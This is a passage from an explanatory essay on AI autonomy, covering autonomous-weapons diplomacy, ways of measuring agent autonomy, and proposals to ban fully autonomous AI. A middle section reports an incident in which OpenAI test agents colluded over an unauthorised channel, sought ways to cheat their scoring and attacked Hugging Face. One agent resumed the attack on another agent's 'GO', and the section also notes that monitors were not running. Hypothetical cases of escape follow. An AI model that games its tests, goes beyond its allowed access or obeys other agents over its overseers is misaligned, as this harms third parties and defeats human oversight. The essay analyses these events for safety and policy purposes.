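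As states prepared for the November conference, Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Austria said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

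Support for a treaty had been growing quickly. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. By the end of the November conference it was over 95, according to coalition figures reported by A News. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

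The CCW works by consensus, however, so one party can block a proposal that all the others support. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the US, Russia and Israel opposed this. The US and Russia prefer national guidelines and consider existing law sufficient.

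The conference compromised on a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Its president said the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported. The experts will work on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. According to another A News report, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start treaty negotiations at once. It still seeks a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

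The mandate also leaves the definition open. Turkey said in September that it understood the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. States that resist a binding treaty may therefore try to narrow the definition during the next two years, for example by exempting supervised guns or widening what counts as a "specific group of targets".

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

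Early in 2026 the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" also became part of a contract dispute in the US. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the US. In February and March the Pentagon took what the journal calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

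On this account, the dispute was about whether a supplier may forbid uses that the law allows. The journal gives a summary rather than the contract itself, so it is weaker evidence for the exact terms each side proposed, but it still shows why the lack of a treaty mattered. No treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires review of many of them but does not ban them. If a supplier accepts "any lawful use", the remaining limits on autonomous weapons are the general laws of war and a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

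The meaning of "fully autonomous" determines how much the safeguard would have prevented. Just Security applies the phrase to any weapon that is able and authorised to select and engage targets without human intervention, which would include the ship's gun in automatic mode. A definition limited to weapons that nobody can stop would exclude the gun.

Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends on what counts as part of it. A language model in a data centre far from any missile might sort surveillance reports and propose targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. On that view, software that chooses the target is part of the weapon, even if an ordinary guided missile delivers the strike.

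In June a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April. The doctrine describes a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions included choosing a target and firing at it, the weapon would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even with a human monitoring it.

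## AI agents: what they can do and what they are allowed to do

A language model by itself only produces text. Before AI can "initiate actions", in the words of the Pentagon's doctrine, another program has to turn some of that text into commands. An AI agent is a model connected to such a program in a repeating cycle. Most agents now do office work and programming.

### From a language model to an agent

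A language model calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. On its own, it can write "delete the file" but cannot delete it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the surrounding program can operate for the model, such as a web search or a command line.

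Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a shop's website rejects some postcodes:

1. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model outputs a request to search the website's code for "postcode".
3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and outputs a request to open one of the files that the search found.
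5. The cycle continues until the model outputs an answer instead of a tool request, or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

The model and the program around it perform computation at every step. At step 3 the loop automates part of a programmer's job, because nobody types the search command. The agent first acts autonomously at step 4, where it chooses a file based on the search results without anyone's approval. If the user had to confirm every tool request, the loop would do the same calculations and run the same searches with much less autonomy.

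### One model in three arrangements

A shop could use the same model in three ways to answer customers' emails:

| Arrangement | What the model does | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Drafts a reply when an employee pastes in an email | The employee |
| Fixed workflow | Sorts each email as a refund request, a complaint or something else | A program with one prepared response to each category |
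| Agent | Looks up the order, then issues a refund, asks for a photograph or writes to the courier | The model's output, based on the results so far |

In the fixed workflow, the model may sort an email wrongly, but the shop's programmers chose the only three things that can happen next, and an analyst can check each one. The agent, however, can combine its tools in orders that nobody listed. With five tools and ten steps, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible sequences, not counting differences in what the agent writes in each email.

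The model is equally capable in all three arrangements, so tests of the model alone cannot show how much autonomy it has in use. Researchers have measured its capability and use separately and have described its autonomy as a design choice.

### Capability: how long a task the model can complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI, measures capability with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

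The hours describe the length of the task, not the agent's running time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in far less time, or fail it. A success rate of one in two would also be unacceptable for most work, and the tasks that a model completes reliably are shorter. Anthropic adds that METR's tests take place in an idealised setting, without human interaction or real consequences. The time horizon therefore does not measure how long people let an agent run or what they let it access.

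### Use: how much people let agents do

Anthropic's study measures this directly for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. That threshold rose to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

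The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If capability alone determined how long agents run, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Comparing 45 minutes with METR's five hours does little to support this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the first figure measures running time and the second measures task difficulty. The lack of jumps is better evidence, and so is a result from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

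By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one before it happens and has little reason to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that users are actively monitoring the agent. It also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

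The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). These mostly look like ordinary management of the work. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool, which is a long time to stay alert given the vigilance research Bainbridge cited.

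The agent also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the model's output reflects real uncertainty. But a model that confidently misreads a request will not stop to ask, so its questions cannot replace an independent check.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But if irreversible calls occurred at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one.

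Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval for every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Its data give this advice some support for actions that a user can undo. Watching and interrupting is not enough for an irreversible action such as sending an email. The email leaves immediately, so what Rødseth and colleagues call the response deadline is close to zero, and the person has to approve the email beforehand. Anthropic also sells the agent, and its data cover only its own customers. About half of those customers' tool calls were for software engineering.

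### Design: five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice developers make. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. To show that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same, they describe an agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. At each level, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

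| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only to remove obstacles, such as a login screen, or to confirm important actions |
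| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can run all day unsupervised but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse the web and run code but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

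This makes the levels more useful than a grade based on test results, although *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, notes that some do measure autonomy by task performance. But users, as well as developers, can change the level. When a Claude Code user turns off approvals, the agent becomes more autonomous even though the model and the product stay the same. A level therefore describes a particular deployment, including its settings.

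The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels could also give the same level to an agent that was deliberately restrained and one that lacks an ability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone. If it fails to reach a set success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. Suppose one agent stops because its developers require approval for payments, and another stops because it cannot work out how to pay. Both might succeed with a user's approval and be assigned Level 4. An evaluator might be able to tell them apart from the record of what the user did, but not from the level alone.

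Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say a closed environment, where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, may be an exception. OpenAI relied on this kind of isolation when it tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into practice software and retrieve a "flag", an item of data that proves it succeeded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

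In OpenAI's test, each agent was allowed to attack its assigned target through a particular weakness. It could also install software from a service inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and work independently. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products to measure the models' full capabilities.

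OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, some of them started exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

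About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents began looking for ways to get a passing score without solving the task. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of this cheating. The agents mainly sought information about how the test was scored, but in their written reasoning they assumed a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the attack did not raise their scores.

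The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched. But among the 533 that had been using the message channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, which an average across all agents would hide. This does not prove that contact with other agents caused the behaviour, because the agents that found the channel usually had impossible tasks.

These counts are estimates. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the records, and they found several errors in its analysis. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, but they say they noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions.

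### What the agents could reach

No person authorised the attack, and the agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. One described the work as "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Others declined to take part. An instruction limits what an agent is allowed to do but, unlike the interlock on the Therac-20, does not physically prevent anything. Isolation was supposed to prevent unauthorised actions, but it failed.

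An agent's access can exceed its authority even if it hasn't broken into anything. In May, agents in training left notes for one another using a shared login that OpenAI had given them to install software. The login worked as configured, but OpenAI had not considered everything it made possible.

A safety analysis of an agent therefore needs separate entries for what its operators intend and what it can reach:

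| What to record | The July evaluation |
|---|---|
| Task | Retrieve a flag from one piece of practice software |
| Authority | Attack that software through one weakness; install packages |
| Intended access | The practice software and an internal package service |
| Actual access | Other agents, the internet, and parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems |
| Capability | Enough to break into real systems, and greater when agents worked together |
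| Human oversight | Staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not grasp their significance |

The operators can determine an agent's intended access from its design, but they can find its actual access only by testing and monitoring, and that access may change while the agent runs. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum level of autonomy and would need renewal if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment. In July the agents gained new access without any such change by the developer.

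Assessments of capability need to cover groups of agents as well as single agents. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached several results that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a long time. A time horizon measured on one agent at a time would not include what agents can do together.

The analysis should also specify whose approval counts. One agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so their "approver" need not be a person. A record showing only that someone approved an action does not establish whether the approver had the authority to do so. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

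Human oversight failed even though staff had noticed warning signs. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

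The instructions and software around the model also affected its behaviour. When OpenAI later repeated the test with those it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result comes from OpenAI itself, and even a rare behaviour can occur when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. Still, it shows that a safety analysis of the model alone would have been incomplete.

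### When does an agent become autonomous?

Some discussions of AI risk assume a sharp line between a system that pursues the goal it was given and an autonomous agent. A contrary argument holds that the two lie on a continuum, and uses a series of imagined systems to show it:

- A trading model, told to make money with a fixed budget, profits by exploiting its firm's confidential customer data.
- A planning system, told to work out in secret how to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner, comes up with a kidnapping and tries it out on a stranger without asking.
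- A model whose testers tell it to build an autonomous version of itself does so, and the new version escapes.
- Another model, told to choose its own goals, gradually stops consulting anyone.

All four follow an instruction, but the later ones look far more autonomous than the first. The last would even meet the strict ISO/IEC definition if it changed its goals without outside control, although it would do so because someone had told it to. So we can't tell whether harm came from misuse or from autonomy just by knowing that the system was following instructions. The trading model could also do serious damage without doing anything most people would call autonomous.

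The events at OpenAI form a similar series. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it. In July, agents asked one another for help with impossible tasks, worked together on ways to cheat, and then attacked another company. Some dropped their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group. On the selection account, the agents had some autonomy from the start because they were already choosing their own steps. Any date given for when they became "fully" autonomous would be somewhat arbitrary.

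This is a problem for rules that apply only above a threshold. Suppose a regulator requires a safety case for any agent that can take more than 50 actions without approval. A developer could add an approval button after every fiftieth action. If users press it without reading, the agent is exempt from the rule but about as dangerous as before. Similarly, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that needs one click to earn money about as risky as one that needs none. Proposals to ban fully autonomous agents also have to define "fully autonomous".

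Adding levels makes each jump smaller but does not remove it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Yet a Level 3 agent that rarely asks for advice may differ only slightly from a Level 4 agent that often asks for approval.

A threshold can be useful even on a continuum. Speed limits work, even though a car at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 30, because speed is measurable and closely related to harm. This is less true of a general label such as "autonomous". Comparable limits for an agent could cover how much money it can spend without approval, which systems its login can reach, and how quickly a person can stop it.

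Autonomy still matters for safety analysis because the degree to which an agent selects its own actions affects how many of them an analyst can foresee. The shop's fixed workflow has three possible responses to an email, and its programmers can test each one before launch. For the agent version, they can test only a sample of the possible sequences of actions, so they also need limits that hold in the untested ones, such as a maximum refund that the payment system enforces whatever the model outputs.

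## The proposal to forbid fully autonomous AI

Some researchers think that nobody should build the most autonomous AI systems, even with spending limits and approval buttons. Their proposals would cover software that does research or writes programs, as well as autonomous weapons. The proposals raise the question of whether a machine can act in ways its makers did not intend, which people were asking long before AI agents existed.

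### Wiener, Samuel and a draughts program

In a May 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that it could. One of his examples was a program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM to play draughts. The program scored a position by adding up features such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It also looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it found. When the score from looking ahead differed from the score of the current position, it adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Samuel had reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in eight to ten hours of play.

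Wiener worried about the speed of machines and the goals they are given. A fast machine may finish acting before people understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late. It also pursues the goal they gave it, which may differ from the one they meant. He imagined a machine that learned strategy from war games and then won a real war by the games' scoring rules, even though the country did not survive.

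Samuel published a refutation in September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intention a machine appears to have is the programmer's, or is derived from the programmer's intention by rules the programmer supplied. In his view, even a program that rewrites its own rules does so because someone specified how.

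Samuel was right that the rules came from him, since he had written the scoring method and the procedure for changing the weights. But Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will, because a machine can follow its maker's instructions exactly and still do something the maker neither foresaw nor wanted. Nobody chose the final weights in Samuel's program, and he could not have listed the moves it would use to beat him.

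### What three proposals would forbid

Three proposals from 2025 draw the line in different places. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would forbid systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. They rank AI systems by how much the model controls:

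1. The model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that developers wrote.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. The model also decides whether to continue and what to do next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

The ban would apply only to the fifth level. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders. An agent at the fifth level could write the missing communication function itself.

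Programming agents such as Claude Code already write and run code routinely. Whether the ban covers them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint and whether the constraint holds. The ban would also miss some dangerous systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to someone's bank account could drain it, but an agent could do that with an ordinary payment function, without writing any new code.

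Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use an older scale with three levels: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is both at the third level and without responsible human oversight. Their ban would therefore permit a system that develops its own objectives under such oversight. It would also permit an unsupervised system that pursues objectives people gave it, although Adewumi and colleagues write that an unsupervised weapon at the second level would be enough to threaten humanity's existence.

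The proposal leaves developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each use. A company could claim to comply by paying someone to click "approve", unless a regulator set a stricter test.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He considers this combination dangerous and would prohibit systems that fully have it, especially "superintelligence" far beyond human ability. He wants "Tool AI" instead, which can be very powerful as long as it avoids the combination and people can control it. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing vehicle rules.

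Aguirre mainly proposes a limit on computation. Training and running a model could use no more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations in total, which was more than any system had used when he wrote, and the model could not run faster than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Systems within these limits that were still highly autonomous, general and capable would need licences, and their developers would face *strict liability*, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless.

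A cap on computation limits autonomy only indirectly, because it would stop a huge model that only answers questions but allow a small one that runs unattended. Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He also cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same rate applied to all AI, in five years developers could do with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations what now takes 10<sup>27</sup>, and regulators would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep pace.

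The advantage of the cap is that inspectors can check it. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and inspectors could also verify roughly where a chip is. If it responds to a signed message within two milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres from the sender, because light travels only 600 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back.

The proposals would treat the same systems quite differently:

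| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Adewumi and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's program | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Driverless taxi | Permitted, because it does not write its own code | Permitted, because people set its destination | Permitted under vehicle rules |
| Agent that writes and runs code all day without approval | Forbidden, unless its isolation counts as a constraint | Permitted while people set its goals | Licence and strict liability if highly capable and general; forbidden above the cap |
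| System that sets its own goals under real supervision | Permitted if it runs no code of its own | Permitted | Depends on its capability, generality and computation |

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) avoids the phrase "fully autonomous". It would let an agent take a fixed number of consecutive steps by itself and prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions, because it argues that individually harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. An agent could exceed the fixed number if its sequence closely resembled one that experience had shown to be very low-risk. Steps are easy to count, but they vary in size. An agent that can write code needs only one step to start a program that performs a million operations.

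### Hancock's warning and the replies to it

Peter Hancock, who had called for built-in limits in 2017, returned to the subject in *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions*, an article in the journal *Human–Computer Interaction*. He doubted that any fully autonomous machine existed yet, but thought technology was heading that way and that people should set limits before such machines arrived. The dangers he considered included threats to humanity's existence.

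The journal published several commentaries. Salmon (2022), in *controlling the demon*, wrote of an "urgent need for controls". Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, agreed that society needed to prepare, but wrote about public opinion rather than the technical forecast. People may expect too much of autonomous agents if they see mainly the benefits, or fear them too much if they see mainly the threats, and either mistake could affect which systems a society accepts.

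Kieslich also called the growth of AI unstoppable. If that were true of the most autonomous systems, a ban would fail, and only limits that work on machines already in use would be useful. Aguirre thinks governments can stop these systems, because training the most powerful models takes scarce hardware and a lot of money. His argument is strong for the largest models but, as he concedes, weakens as computation gets cheaper.

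### Testing the argument for a ban

The strongest argument for a ban combines Wiener's two worries with the scale of harm that concerns Aguirre:

1. A fully autonomous machine takes actions that nobody chose and that its makers could not have listed.
2. The goal people give it may leave out something they care about.
3. Some of its actions will be complete, or impossible to undo, before anyone can stop them.
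4. If it is very capable and has wide access, one of those actions could be catastrophic.
5. Nobody should build something that could cause a catastrophe without good evidence that it won't.
6. Nobody can yet provide such evidence for machines of this kind.

If all six are true, nobody should build such a machine yet. (Adewumi and colleagues would drop the "yet", since they reject any time limit.)

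We can test whether this argument is specifically about autonomy by replacing "a fully autonomous machine" in its premises with "a technology", "a computing machine" or "an automated machine". If a premise is still true after the replacement, it gives no reason to forbid autonomy in particular.

| Premise | Technology | Computation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions nobody could list | Not in general: a hammer | Not in general: a payroll program | Not in general: a thermostat |
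| 2. Incomplete goal | Sometimes true | True: Robodebt's averaging | True: MCAS |
| 3. Too late to stop | True: an explosive | True: the Therac-25's beam | True: a contact mine |
| 4. Possible catastrophe | True: a nuclear weapon | True: a false missile warning | True: an automatic launch system |
| 5. Evidence required first | True | True | True |
| 6. No such evidence yet | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

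The premises about irreversible actions, catastrophe and the need for evidence apply equally to older machines. A National Academies forum report cites Austria's use of unmanned balloons to carry explosives to Venice in 1849 as an example of automation in war. The balloons did not select targets, but they carried no crew who could call off the attack.

Mitchell and colleagues end their paper with a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason for people to check a warning before they act on it. But the computers gave a false report and did not choose a course of action, so the example supports a rule about computation at least as well as it supports a ban on autonomy.

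Several of the 12 arguments that Adewumi and colleagues offer also apply to technology that is not autonomous. For example, conveyor belts and accounting software put people out of work too. As evidence of growing risk, Adewumi and colleagues cite an OECD count of AI incidents in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. The count ends in January 2024, before companies began to market AI agents widely, so it provides little evidence about autonomy.

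Nobody can list an autonomous machine's actions beforehand, so evidence of its safety is hard to obtain. This difficulty is specific to autonomy and does not come from the lack of a human operator, since an engineer can tell what a small unattended script will do by reading it. But large conventional programs are harder to check, as the Therac-25 showed, so autonomy differs from computation partly in degree.

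A machine whose actions nobody can list still needs capability and access to cause a catastrophe, and a learning thermostat has neither. The argument therefore supports a ban on a combination of properties, as Aguirre proposes, more strongly than a ban on writing code or setting goals.

Another objection to the demand for evidence is that delay also leads to deaths if autonomous systems would have sped up medical research. Adewumi and colleagues respond to the claim that people are a bottleneck by arguing that removing them would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That does not address the harm to people whose illnesses stay untreated for longer. How strict the requirement for evidence should be depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and on how much of the benefit Tool AI could provide without the risk.

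### High automation with high human control

Mitchell and colleagues assume that people lose whatever control a system gains. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who also wrote a commentary on Hancock's article, disputes this. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he criticised scales like Sheridan's ten levels, on which more automation always means less human control. He treated them as two dimensions:

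| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A camera sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses what to photograph and when. Some hospital pumps for pain relief divide the work in a similar way. The patient presses a button for another dose, and the pump does not deliver it if the last dose was too recent. The patient has more control than with a fixed drip, and the pump prevents an overdose.

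Shneiderman accepts low human control in some cases, such as an airbag, which has to inflate before anyone could approve it. Mitchell and colleagues are right that the user gives up control of any single choice the agent makes, such as which file to pick. But a person can gain control over the whole job by deciding the few things that matter, such as the budget and who receives the result. This works only if the person knows beforehand which decisions those are. The photographer does, but someone who supervises an agent through hundreds of unfamiliar steps may not.

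### When human intervention makes things worse

The power to override AI, which the HFES considers essential, can do harm when the machine is right. In July 2002 two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated their advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend instead. They obeyed him, the other crew obeyed their system, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. The rules on which instruction to follow had been unclear, and aviation authorities later specified that pilots should follow the system.

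Experiments on less dramatic tasks support the same conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 studies in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding people reduced performance when the AI alone outperformed them, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

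These are average results, and a supervisor may be most useful in rare cases. Suppose a machine makes one catastrophic error in every 100,000 decisions, and a supervisor catches half of these but introduces 5 small errors in every 1,000 decisions. Over 200,000 decisions, the supervisor prevents one catastrophe on average and adds 1,000 small errors. That would be worthwhile for missile warnings but probably not for sorting post.

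The reviewer also has to keep paying attention. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this becomes harder as machines improve, and an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the same effect with AI. He gave 181 recruiters algorithmic help of varying quality in assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one.

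Aguirre expects something similar among managers and commanders. If an AI system's advice is repeatedly good, the person in charge will end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". He asks how a chief executive could run a company in which everyone else worked a hundred times faster. The staff would do about five months of today's work in one working day.

This evidence is a serious problem for Adewumi and colleagues, who propose responsible human oversight as the remedy for nearly every risk. It is equally a problem for a company that calls its agent safe because someone is watching it. Limits that do not depend on anyone's attention, such as the pain pump's maximum dose, avoid this problem.

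### Automation with an owner

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "autonomous" because it draws attention away from companies. At a US congressional roundtable in 2023, she recommended the word "automation" instead of "AI", because it prompts useful questions about what is being automated, who benefits, and who is accountable if it goes wrong. That year, she and three co-authors from an earlier paper on language models responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that the builders of such systems are accountable for them, and criticised the letter for focusing on imaginary "powerful digital minds". Margaret Mitchell was one of the four, so a person can evidently hold builders responsible and also want to forbid some of what they build.

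Rehak (2025) argues in more detail, in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, that developers and operators set a system's goals from outside, and that any variation in its output comes from randomness the developers built in. He would therefore say "automated driving" instead of "autonomous driving", and he thinks that talk of machine agency diverts attention from the organisations that program or buy these systems. An essay on AIhub traces part of the confusion to the difference between the engineers' sense of "autonomy" and Kant's. For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, and it makes them responsible for what they do.

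The concern about responsibility is justified. After the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, although Uber had switched off the car's factory braking system. A company can escape responsibility even if nobody believes the machine is to blame, but vague talk of what "the car decided" makes it easier.

Renaming the machine does not make it more predictable, however. Rehak accepts that engineers originally used "autonomous" to describe machines with more flexibility in their choice of means, which is close to the selection account. His claim that the goals come from outside is essentially Samuel's, and Wiener's answer to Samuel still applies. An owner can be fully responsible for a machine without knowing what it will do next.

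Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Liability is an important part of Aguirre's plan, partly because a legislature can introduce it quickly, but he concludes that it cannot by itself prevent large-scale harm to the public.

### Testing the argument against a ban

An opponent of a ban can combine these positions into an argument of their own:

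1. A machine can do harm only through what it can reach, and people can limit that.
2. Companies build and run the machine, and the law can make them answer for it.
3. People can keep control of a highly automated machine.
4. Machines that choose their own actions can prevent some harms that fixed programs and slow human reactions cannot.

On this view, governments should restrict what machines can reach and hold their owners responsible, without forbidding autonomy.

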